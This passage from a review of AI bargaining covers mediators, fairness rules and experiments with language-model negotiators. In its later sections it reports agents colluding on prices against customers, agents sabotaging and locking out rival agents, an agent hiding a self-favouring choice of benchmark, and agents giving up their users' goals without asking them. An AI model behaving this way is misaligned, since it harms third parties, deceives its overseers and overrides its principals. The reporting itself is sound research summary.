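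Desai and colleagues also tested the rule in a small grid world with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that one move in five would fail. When moves always succeeded, the system first headed for the second principal's goal, but turned towards the first principal's after eight successes. Each success multiplied the odds in the first principal's favour by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight multiplied them by about six. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell to zero because it had thought failure impossible.

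### Should the better forecaster gain influence?

The case for the rule is that both principals choose it knowing how it works, and each expects to gain. A principal who loses therefore has little ground for complaint when the other's prediction comes true.

But Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because they disagree. If red and green are equally likely, each can expect 15 from the bet, which is less than the 20 they would get from half a cake. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's objection that people are the authorities on their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. A system that knew the true odds would serve Alice and Bob badly by settling their bet.

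The result also depends on an assumption that Critch and Russell call critical, which is that the principals know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. If the museum learned that the university was 90% sure of the launch, it should ask what the university knew. Otherwise, a company with better data could win one bet after another and gradually take over a system meant to serve both sides. It would gain that control by predicting better, which has little to do with need or with what each side contributed.

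If the system has to ask the principals for their beliefs, a principal may also gain by exaggerating. One that gives an event a probability of 0.9 but claims to be certain of it raises its expected weight slightly, from 0.688 to 0.692, if the other principal honestly reports 0.3. If the event then doesn't happen, the principal that exaggerated permanently loses all its influence, as in the grid world. The principals could set a minimum weight, though each would give up some of its expected gain. That seems a sensible precaution when a system serves people with unequal access to information. The rule without a minimum is easier to defend for two well-informed companies that want to bet.

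### What a mediator can achieve when the parties may lie

A mediator that asks both sides for private figures and trusts the answers gives them a reason to lie. If it set the price of the used press halfway between the two companies' figures, it would be running the split-the-difference auction, and the buyer would understate its figure while the seller would overstate its own.

Economists call a procedure *incentive-compatible* if each side does best by telling the truth when the other side does too, which is the honesty condition Myerson and Satterthwaite use. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a framework for testing negotiation between language models, uses a stricter condition, that honesty must be the best response whatever the other agents do.

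According to the *revelation principle*, the parties can reach any equilibrium outcome of any bargaining procedure by reporting honestly to a mediator with a suitable rule. The mediator bluffs on each party's behalf, as the program does in the argument behind Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

Suppose the press is again worth $60,000 to the manufacturer and $40,000 to the foundry. The mediator takes these figures, adjusts them as each company would have done when bluffing in the auction, and announces that there is no deal. It has to refuse the trade even though the reported figures show a gain of $20,000 in total. If it made exceptions, the companies would expect them and start misreporting their values again. A human mediator might find it hard to keep refusing such trades, so a program that can't depart from its rule has an advantage here.

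The mediator could also name a fixed price of $50,000 and ask both sides to say yes or no. Each side then does best by answering honestly, whatever the other does, and this deal goes through. But the companies miss every worthwhile deal in which both figures are above $50,000 or both are below it.

If the companies join before either knows its own figure and can't withdraw afterwards, the mediator can arrange every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. It adjusts what each company pays or receives by the average effect of that company's report on the other. This gives each company a reason to report honestly, and the adjustments cancel out.

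| Mediator's rule | When honesty is best | Value $60,000, cost $40,000 | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff for both sides | If the other side is honest | No deal | $14,100 |
| Fixed price of $50,000 | Always | Deal | $12,500 |
| Adjusted payments, no withdrawal | If the other side is honest | Deal | $16,700 |

With the adjusted payments, the companies can expect about $8,300 each when they join, compared with $7,000 each under the first rule. But a manufacturer that later finds the press worthless to it expects to lose $8,300, and one that finds it worth less than about $41,000 would want to withdraw. A mediator can therefore do better than haggling, but only if it can hold the parties to a promise they made before they knew their own figures.

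All of this assumes that the parties can describe their preferences completely, which is difficult for a contract with dozens of terms. A mediator could ask an easier question, such as whether each side would like an earlier or a later delivery date. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one party wants to minimize x² and the other (x − 1)², so one prefers x = 0 and the other x = 1. The fair compromise is one half. If the mediator moves its proposal by the equally weighted sum of the two preferred directions, they cancel and the proposal stays where it started, so whoever picks the first proposal determines the result.

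### Mediators that propose terms

A mediator has plenty of room to improve on the deals language models reach by bargaining freely. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 trading tasks and found that they reached agreements easily, but rarely good ones. Claude's agreements reached the Pareto frontier most often, in 21.2% of tasks, but only 8.5% were both efficient and fair by the study's measure.

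The best evidence that a mediator helps comes from an experiment with people. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 participants negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. After a pair reached a deal, a language model that kept each side's information confidential could propose a better one. The new deal replaced the old one only if both sides accepted it, which they did 87% of the time. Participants with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those without it.

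This design requires little of the parties because the original deal stands if either side objects. In the castings case, suppose the agents have agreed on six weeks at $90,000. A mediator with access to the true costs could propose three weeks at any price between $94,000 and $102,000, and both companies would gain. But the mediator can't help if talks end without a deal. The first deal also becomes the disagreement point, so a company that expects a mediator has more reason to bargain hard over it.

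Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, build the fairness norm into the system that makes the proposal. Models trained on human negotiations copy people's habits, such as settling early for a poor deal. The researchers use a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a proposal step by step. It works as follows:

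1. A network summarises the parties' situations, including their disagreement points, resources and priorities.
2. The diffusion model uses this summary to generate a utility for each party.
3. In the last steps, a correction pushes the utilities away from results that leave someone below the disagreement point, fall short of the largest product of gains, or lie off the Pareto frontier.

Every proposal in the tests gave each party at least as much as its outside option. On artificial problems with a known answer, the proposals achieved 99.45% of the Nash solution's efficiency. On two collections of human negotiations, they achieved 88.67% and 54.24%, 20 to 60 percentage points better than generative models without the correction.

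Correcting the proposal directly may be more reliable than depending on training to make a model fair. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* argues for this approach and cites research in which third-party enforcement only partly reduced unfair behaviour by language models. But the correction can't detect false inputs. If the university falsely claimed to have an older telescope to fall back on, even a perfectly guided system would give it a larger share. Someone would also have to turn the proposed utilities into an actual schedule.

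### Mediating the choice of agent

A mediator could step in earlier, when the principals choose their agents. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, treats this choice as a separate game, because an agent's performance depends on which agent it meets. Tennenholtz also developed program equilibrium.

One of their examples involves two companies that must choose a communication format for their agents. If both choose ordinary language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both lose 2. The mediator promises to pay 8 to any company that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. A mediator can therefore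 prevent a failure without paying anything, but in this case it also decides which company gets 5. It could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both, which would give each an average of 4.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used real results from a benchmark in which 13 language models bargained by alternating offers. They treated each pair's average utilities as the payoffs in a game between two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose a model. In the only equilibrium, both choose a Claude model, and their utilities are about 0.047 and 0.026, or 0.073 in total.

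| Mediator's rule | Total utility | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | |
| Allow only Gemini models, except one | 0.082 | +11% |
| Recommend models and give vouchers to those who comply | 0.095 | +30% |

The vouchers would cost the platform about 0.0073 on average, or a third of the improvement. The exception in the second row matters because, if the mediator also allowed Gemini 1.5 Flash, there would be another equilibrium in which both people chose it and did worse than without any mediator. A platform would need good data on every pairing before it could restrict the choice safely, and new data whenever a developer released a model. The models in this test are several generations old, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for choosing a particular rule.

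### Contracts that agents write for themselves

Agents can also bind themselves without a mediator choosing the terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) tested this in a board game. Two players cross a grid of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green ones for neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing.

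Players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but can also break these promises. Six language models, each playing against itself, broke 32% of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a separate language model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payments, both players approved the list, and a program enforced it. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model reread the whole conversation each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

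With the enforced list, the players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the enforced list, 61% without a contract and 46% with the ordinary-language contract. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with an ordinary-language contract seemed to rely on it too much. They proposed half as many further trades and often turned trades down because they thought the contract was enough.

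The results were less encouraging on boards where only one player needed help. The enforced list raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, but the stronger player's score did not rise significantly. Without a contract, no model had found a way for both players to do better than they would have done alone.

Such deals are possible in principle. A stronger player who crosses alone in six moves keeps 10 chips and scores 70, while the weaker player scores 0. If the stronger player pays for one of the weaker player's moves and the weaker player pays for two of the stronger player's, the stronger player scores 75 and the weaker player 65. To find this deal, the stronger player has to notice that the contract makes a new route possible. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models missed such opportunities and chose balanced terms instead.

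The form of the contract also affected how evenly the players shared the gains. When they could promise each other points instead of squares, the terms were often very unequal. On the boards with one stronger player, only one side received any points in 39% of contracts, and a stronger player that made a take-it-or-leave-it demand gained an average of 7.4 points from the terms. The models were fairly small or old, the game was simple and had no hidden information, and most of the models played each board only once per contract type. Stronger models might find the better deals, or they might drive harder bargains.

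*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studied what happens when one party writes the contract for everyone. Two learning agents collect coins, and one produces more value per coin than the other. A third learning program writes the contract, offering both agents the same share of what they produce and keeping the rest. Either agent can refuse and stand still.

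| Contract writer | Equality (1 = equal) | Total wealth | Poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its own wealth | 0.64 | 8.6 | −0.3 |
| Always pays two thirds | 0.95 | 44.9 | 11.0 |
| Also penalises unequal wealth | 0.99 | 45.3 | 14.7 |

The greedy writer offered the agents so little that they produced far less, and it ended up with less wealth than it could have had. The fixed share of two thirds produced almost as much total wealth as the trained fairness rule, so most of the improvement came from paying the agents enough. The fairness rule mainly helped the poorest party. It also left the two agents with similar wealth although one was more productive, which someone who thinks reward should follow contribution would call unfair.

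### Who chooses the rule?

Someone has to appoint a neutral mediator, and that choice can become another bargaining problem. In *CoopEval* (2026), a test of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, each agent designs a mediator or contract, then votes for every design it finds acceptable. The winning mediator's full plan is public before anyone uses it. With many voters, this process may select a design that most of them accept, but with only two, each may approve only its own design, and a random tie-break then decides.

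The parties could instead negotiate the mediator's settings. *Bargaining Over Bias* proposes this for AI systems that several groups must share, where designers usually set the rules alone. Each contract specifies how large a disparity between groups the system may produce, how much weight harm should get, and how much accuracy the parties will give up for fairness. The parties first use medians to narrow the options, then apply Nash bargaining. In simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds, this Median-then-Nash protocol reached agreement every time, whereas a rule requiring unanimity never did. Its social welfare score was 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

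Using the median is attractive when parties may lie about what they want. If three groups want a disparity limit of 2%, 5% and 10%, the median is 5%. The last group can't raise the median by demanding 50%, although it could raise an average that way. This protection holds when each group prefers limits closer to its own favourite, but it may not hold after the Nash stage that follows.

The welfare figures need more caution. They add up how satisfied the simulated stakeholders were with the terms, which *Bargaining Over Bias* explicitly separates from what later happens to the groups the system affects. They leave out people who took no part in the bargaining. The sum is also an awkward measure for Nash bargaining, which maximises a product. In the telescope case, the sum is higher for research-only use than for shared nights, but few people would call research-only use the better compromise.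 Yang and Nyarko's experiment is much stronger evidence because real people decided whether to accept the new terms, though it covered only one kind of sale.

### Why would a strong party join?

A party that does well without a mediator may have little reason to accept one. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two companies bargain through agents, and one company can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without mediation, each company gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the company that loses it gets 3.85 and the other gets 4.62. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the company that loses its tool is slightly worse off and would oppose the ban. The other company gains 0.72, more than enough to compensate it for the loss of 0.05. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that designers could require a mediator to leave nobody worse off, which would rule out the ban unless it came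 with such compensation.

Compensation works only if the strong party can't get more by refusing. A large buyer might do better by making each supplier a final offer, or by insisting on a mediator that its own software vendor runs. Platforms and the law could require both sides to use a neutral mediator, but no higher authority can require this of two states.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier paper on the shifting weights, describes a different reason for states to join. If they can't agree on how a shared AI system should treat their interests, each may build its own, which could start an arms race that leaves them less time to make their systems safe. Even a strong state might prefer a modest share of a safe system to winning such a race. Critch therefore wants joint ownership to be as attractive as possible to each side. The shifting weights help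 because principals with different beliefs both expect to gain from them.

But those expectations change once the system starts to act. In the grid world, the second principal expected to do well until the system turned towards the other goal, and then the principal's estimate of its future reward fell sharply. Desai and colleagues note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Two companies could guard against this by signing a contract that a court would enforce, but a state that had lost most of its influence over a shared system could try to seize it or build its own. A rival that foresaw this might never agree to share one.

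## How do language-model agents bargain in experiments?

Bargaining theory mostly assumes that each agent works out its best strategy, but no theorem predicts the habits that language models pick up from human writing, later training and their instructions. Researchers therefore study how the models bargain by giving them tasks with known payoffs, letting them negotiate many times and comparing the results with the best deals available.

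### A competition between 451 agents

Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University organised the largest of these tests, a competition with 278 entrants from more than 40 countries. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 180,098 negotiations. The entrants wrote *prompts*, instructions in ordinary language that told an agent how to negotiate. Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so differences in how well they did could come only from their prompts or from chance.

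In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. The entrants then saw how their agents had done and revised their prompts. The final round had 197 agents and three tasks: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each task. The chair negotiation was only about price, so every dollar the buyer saved was a dollar the seller lost. The two contracts had several terms that mattered more to one side than to the other, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

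The researchers measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two agents created together, how many messages they needed and how good an impression each left on the other. In the contract tasks, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and received 500 if the talks failed. In the chair task, an agent's score was the difference between the agreed price and what a used-furniture shop offered, or zero if there was no deal.

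Another model, GPT-4.5, rated every prompt from 0 to 100 on two traits, and a prompt could ask for both. *Warmth* meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs, and *dominance* meant being firm and pressing one's own interests.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often |
| Value claimed in the chair task | More | More |
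| Points earned in the contract tasks | More | No clear difference |
| Points earned in the contract tasks, counting only deals | Fewer | More |
| Value created for both sides | More | No clear difference |

Warm agents did better mainly because their talks failed less often. When the researchers counted only the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and no longer created significantly more value. Warmth therefore doesn't seem to have helped the agents find better trades. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but lost part of this advantage through failed talks.

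Whether a warm agent outscores a dominant one depends on the disagreement point, which is what an agent gets if talks fail. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 95% of the time and earns 1,800 points per deal, while a dominant agent reaches one 80% of the time and earns 2,000. If failed talks are worth 500 points, the warm agent averages 1,735 points and the dominant one 1,700. If they are worth 1,500, the warm agent averages 1,785 and the dominant one 1,900. The competition's organisers chose the value of failure, and a company with a good alternative supplier might do better with a tougher agent.

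The entrants also chose their own prompts, so people who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. But the transcripts support the idea that warmth itself helped. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, and agents that did these things reached more deals. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal, although a long conversation may be a sign of disagreement rather than its cause.

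MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. The designer of "The Art of the Deal" told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. These refusals made extreme demands unprofitable, which is roughly the effect Yudkowsky wanted from his acceptance rule. "Therapist 2.0" was told to put rapport above everything else, but also to use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It reached many deals and did well for itself.

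### Planning, deception and the choice of model

The agent that earned the most points in the contract tasks planned before it made an offer. Its prompt told it to work through five steps and keep the results hidden from the other side:

1. Identify its role and rank its goals.
2. Work out how much each term of the contract matters.
3. Set an acceptable price range and a point at which to walk away.
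4. Estimate what the other side wants and what it might know.
5. Compare several strategies and choose one.

This agent was in the 99th percentile for value created, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest rating of any agent. Unlike warmth, planning seems to have helped both sides find better trades. But the evidence comes from one very successful entry, not from a comparison of many agents with and without a plan. Newer models often reason before they answer without being asked, so a prompt like this may help them less.

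Some agents manipulated their counterparts into revealing private information. One of them ranked among the best at claiming value but near the bottom for the impression it left, and the competition's scoring penalised it for those poor ratings. In a real one-off sale, the agent's principal might not care what the other agent thought, but in repeated business the other company could refuse to deal with that principal again. Every negotiation in the competition was a one-off, so the results don't measure how a bad reputation would affect later deals.

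The ratings came from language models. Vaccaro and colleagues compared such ratings with people's and found a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that people would also prefer the warmer agents on average, but the correlation is too weak to predict how a particular person would feel about a particular deal.

The prompts had to work in more than one situation, because most entrants practised on the sale of a lamp before their agents were given the other tasks. But nobody tested the prompts on a second model. *Agentic markets* notes that the performance of language-model agents depends strongly on the prompt, the details of the software and the environment. In Project Swap, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. A winning prompt for GPT-4o-mini may therefore be of little help to an agent built on a current model.

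### People, language models and a calculating program

Two groups of bargainers can produce the same total gain in very different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared people, language models and a program written for the task in a trading game played in groups of three. Each game had two, three or four colours of chip, and each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour, so two players could both gain from a trade if they valued the same colour differently.

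The players took turns proposing trades, such as four green chips for five red ones, until each had made three proposals. The other two decided at the same time whether to accept. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade. The 216 human participants played 144 games for money and kept their gains from one of their two games. The researchers then repeated the same games with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the program.

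The program is a *Bayesian agent*, meaning that it assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have and updates these probabilities as it learns more. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. If another player refuses to give a red chip for a green one, the program infers that a red chip is worth at least $0.50 to that player and rules out all lower values.

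The researchers calculated the largest total gain the three players could have reached with full information. The results for the games with three colours were:

| Players | Share of the largest total gain | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips offered for each chip requested, in accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
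| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The difference in total gain between people and GPT-4o is small enough to be due to chance, but people gained almost three times as much from the trades they proposed as GPT-4o did from its own. GPT-4o typically offered far more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted.

The totals don't show this difference because they include both agents' gains from every trade. Suppose each trade creates $2 of gain, and two agents each propose one trade that the other accepts. If both are generous and keep only $0.40 from their own proposals, each gets another $1.60 from the other's proposal and ends up with $2. If both are tough and keep $1.60, each also ends up with $2. But if a generous agent meets a tough one, the generous agent gets $0.80 and the tough one gets $3.20. The total is $4 in all three cases.

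Each group in the study had only one type of player, so the researchers never saw GPT-4o bargain with a tougher opponent. They warn that such an opponent could exploit GPT-4o's habit of conceding, which seems likely. A company that tested its agent only against copies of that agent wouldn't notice the problem.

People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, even though they were anonymous strangers whose reputations weren't at stake. People can follow this simple norm without knowing each other's values, but it doesn't make their gains equal. If one player trades five blue chips for five red ones and values each red chip $0.60 more than a blue one, that player gains $3. If the other player values each blue chip only $0.10 more than a red one, that player gains $0.50. The trade looks fair to both because neither can see the other's gain.

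The Bayesian agents did best in all three versions of the game, even though the other players often refused their proposals. Their advantage might be smaller in real negotiations. The program knew the exact range of possible values, and its opponents were copies of itself that accepted any profitable trade, whereas people often reject unfair ones. An agent whose proposal was refused also lost only one turn, while a real supplier might stop negotiating.

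The language models in this study date from May 2024. The researchers tried to improve their bargaining by prompting them to list three possible trades and then choose the best, but this raised GPT-4o's share of the total gain only from 62% to 64%. Newer models can do much better, at least in some tasks. For example, pairs of GPT-5 agents did better than pairs of business students in Zhu and colleagues' job negotiations. The best model in Bergemann and colleagues' tests made extreme opening demands, which also suggests that language models do not all concede too easily now.

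### Mistakes that harm an agent's own principal

Some of the trades in the chip game were plain mistakes. In the two-colour version, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 on the trades that it proposed and another player accepted. At least half of these trades lost it money, even though it was instructed not to propose a trade at a loss.

The setup may have contributed to these losses. When people drafted a proposal, their screen showed what their chips would be worth if it was accepted. Models drafting a proposal were given the value of each chip but had to calculate the total themselves. When a model responded to someone else's proposal, though, its prompt stated how much it would gain or lose. Ordinary software could do the same calculation for every proposal and block the unprofitable ones.

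Such a check wouldn't catch a deal that is profitable but closes off a better one. In one game, a player who valued blue chips at $0.30 and red ones at $0.10 accepted nine blue chips for nine red ones, gaining $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have gained the first player $2, but that player had only one red chip left. GPT-4o often ended up in this position because it committed its chips early. It had no way to predict later offers, but an agent that waited longer would have kept more options open.

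The smaller models in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, had a different weakness. About 90% of their offers exchanged one chip for one other. They rarely proposed a trade at a loss, but they also rarely proposed one that would have gained them much. A limit on losses would have made these models look reliable, even though the people they bargained for would have missed most of the available gain.

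Newer models still make some elementary mistakes. In *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers at a loss. A company can prevent such errors by setting a fixed limit on what the agent can accept, as long as it has given the agent the right figure.

An agent that believes false information is harder to protect. Anthropic tested this in experiments published in August 2026. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had told the agent that any of them might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. When that rate was set higher, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while that of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

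The agents in this test weren't bargaining, and a negotiator would often have less information for judging a claim. If the foundry's agent says that another customer has offered $105,000, the manufacturer's agent may have no other source to check this against. An agent that believes such statements without question could pay too much without breaking any of its instructions.

Agents can also miss the best option even when none of them has a reason to lie. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were spread among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

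This experiment gives some support to using one system to act for both sides, since that system could combine facts that separate agents never mention to each other. But the agents in Anthropic's groups all wanted the same result, so none had the reasons a company has to give a shared system false information.

### Collusion against customers

Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm other people. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game as sellers of the same product, with customers buying from the cheapest seller. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and had instructions to maximise its own profit. If sellers consider only the current round, they undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

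When the agents could exchange private messages, they colluded. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate, and by the third, they had agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed every direct channel of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list.

Such an arrangement can last if each seller expects to earn more by keeping to it than by undercutting the others. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 30 customers, so each makes a profit of 50 per round. A seller that charges slightly less can win all 30 customers and make almost 150, but only until the others cut their prices too. If its profit then falls to zero, it does better to keep its price at 15 whenever it expects the arrangement to last more than three rounds. The sellers don't need to read each other's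 code or exchange messages, as long as each can see the others' prices.

Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in full competition would also charge the same amount, close to their cost. The harm depends on how far above cost the price stays. A competition authority that looked only for secret messages would miss collusion that happens without them, but if it relied only on matching prices, it would suspect competitive markets too.

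Other developers' models behaved similarly in an auction. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes agents that agreed on price floors, enforced them and took turns at the profitable trades, although nothing in their prompts suggested it. The researchers scored each game for illegality. The score reached 7 or more in 75% of games with xAI's Grok 4, 71% with DeepSeek R1, 51% with OpenAI's o3 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude ran without its reasoning mode, which skews the comparison somewhat, in one direction or the other, for reasons unrelated to its values. All of these models date from 2025, but Anthropic's pricing game shows that newer ones collude as well.

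Small changes in the setup can matter here too. Neves and Bussmann (2026), researchers at Brazil's competition authority, simulated a market in which language models acted as the two sellers. The results differed between English and Portuguese. When the agents communicated, they also behaved in new ways, such as imitating concern about collusion. An agent that writes about the dangers of price fixing may therefore still fix prices, so a regulator would have to check what it charges.

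The agents in these markets made a profit as instructed, so from their principals' point of view they did nothing wrong. More loyal agents wouldn't prevent the harm to third parties, and the usual measures of negotiating skill wouldn't detect it. The "value created" in the MIT competition, for example, counts only the two negotiators' points. If two foundries agreed on a high price for castings, they would score well on such a measure even though the manufacturer would pay more.

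Copies of one model don't always cooperate, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another test, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes such failures to conformity, the tendency of agents in the same situation to make the same choice. Conformity makes it easy for a group to settle on a high price, but if one agent makes a bad choice, the others probably will too.

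### From sabotage to a truce

Anthropic also studied agents whose instructions directly conflicted. It told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran this test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

Whichever model was used, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that kept stopping the others' work and disguised their own code as a rival's. Only one language could win, so their interests conflicted over the result. But all three agents would have been better off avoiding the fight, because it wasted everyone's work.

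When the conflicts ended, either one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access, or all but one gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

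These agents often made peace once they understood that the others were also following instructions. Unlike the states in Fearon's account of war, they had little reason to mislead each other, so an honest explanation could end the fight. Agents negotiating a price have more reason to hide information, so they may not reach agreement as often.

Some truces also came after an agent had used force. In some runs, a Mythos agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. By then it was in a much stronger position than the others, because it had shown that it could win. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action faster.

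In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter with a contest in which they compared the software's performance in each language and kept the fastest version. The agent working in Rust had proposed a measure that would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it reminded itself not to let the others notice. It won, and the other two agents accepted the result. The contest looks fair even so, since every agent had the same chance to enter and the result was easy to check.

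The losing agents gave up what their users had asked for without consulting them. A person in the same position might have accepted a neutral test or insisted on another measure, such as how easily the company's staff could maintain the code. The agents that held the contest made that decision themselves, under terms that the most strategic of them had chosen, while the agents that stopped and called for a human left it to their users.

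## Do people with weaker agents get worse deals?

An agent can reach agreement with other agents and still fail its own principal, as the losing agents in the software contest did when they gave up what their users had asked for. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates failures between agents from failures between an agent and its principal. In a *delegation game*, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The paper calls it a problem of *control* when an agent doesn't do what its principal would want, and a problem of *cooperation* when agents serve their principals faithfully but don't work well together.

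In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beachfront. The first car's score comes first:

| First car \ Second car | Motorway | Beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car scores more on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3 each. If a coin toss decided which car took the motorway, they would average 4 each. This cooperation problem would exist even if each car's goals exactly matched its passengers'.

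But the first passenger prefers the beachfront. Suppose it is worth 6 to her and the motorway 2, with the same losses from traffic, while the second passenger's car already follows his preferences. If both cars take the motorway, she gets −1 and he gets 3. If her car followed her preferences too, it would take the beachfront, and both passengers would get 6. In this case, fixing the control problem also removes the conflict, so the cars don't need to negotiate.

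Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem again, into what the agents want and how good they are at getting it. This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it compares | Value if both cars take the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | A car's preferences and its passenger's | 0.16 for the first car, 1 for the second |
| Individual capability | A car's score and the best and worst it could get, given the other car's choice | 1 for both |
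| Collective alignment | Each car's preferences and those of an imaginary car that maximises the total | 0.35 |
| Collective capability | The cars' total score, the total in the worst equilibrium and the highest possible total | 0 |

Preferences have no common unit, so the researchers rescale them before comparing them. In their experiments, they subtract a party's average utility from each of its utilities, then divide each result by the square root of the sum of the squared results. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two rescaled lists. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.

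Any one of these measures can change while the other three stay the same, so an agent that represents its principal perfectly may still cooperate badly. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even perfectly aligned and individually capable agents can lose their principals almost everything at stake, so giving everyone an equally good agent wouldn't prevent such losses. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of this kind of loss in *Worse Together*, which tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks with simulated users, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled or overrode other users' requests.

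Agents that scored 1 on individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability would reach the Pareto frontier, but they might still divide the gains unequally by giving one principal's interests more weight than the other's. The framework measures results by the principals' average utility, which doesn't change if a strong agent gets an extra $5 out of a weak one. To find out how much a principal loses by having a weak agent, researchers have to compare what each side gets.

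### A market with stronger and weaker agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Everyone had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system, without consulting anyone.

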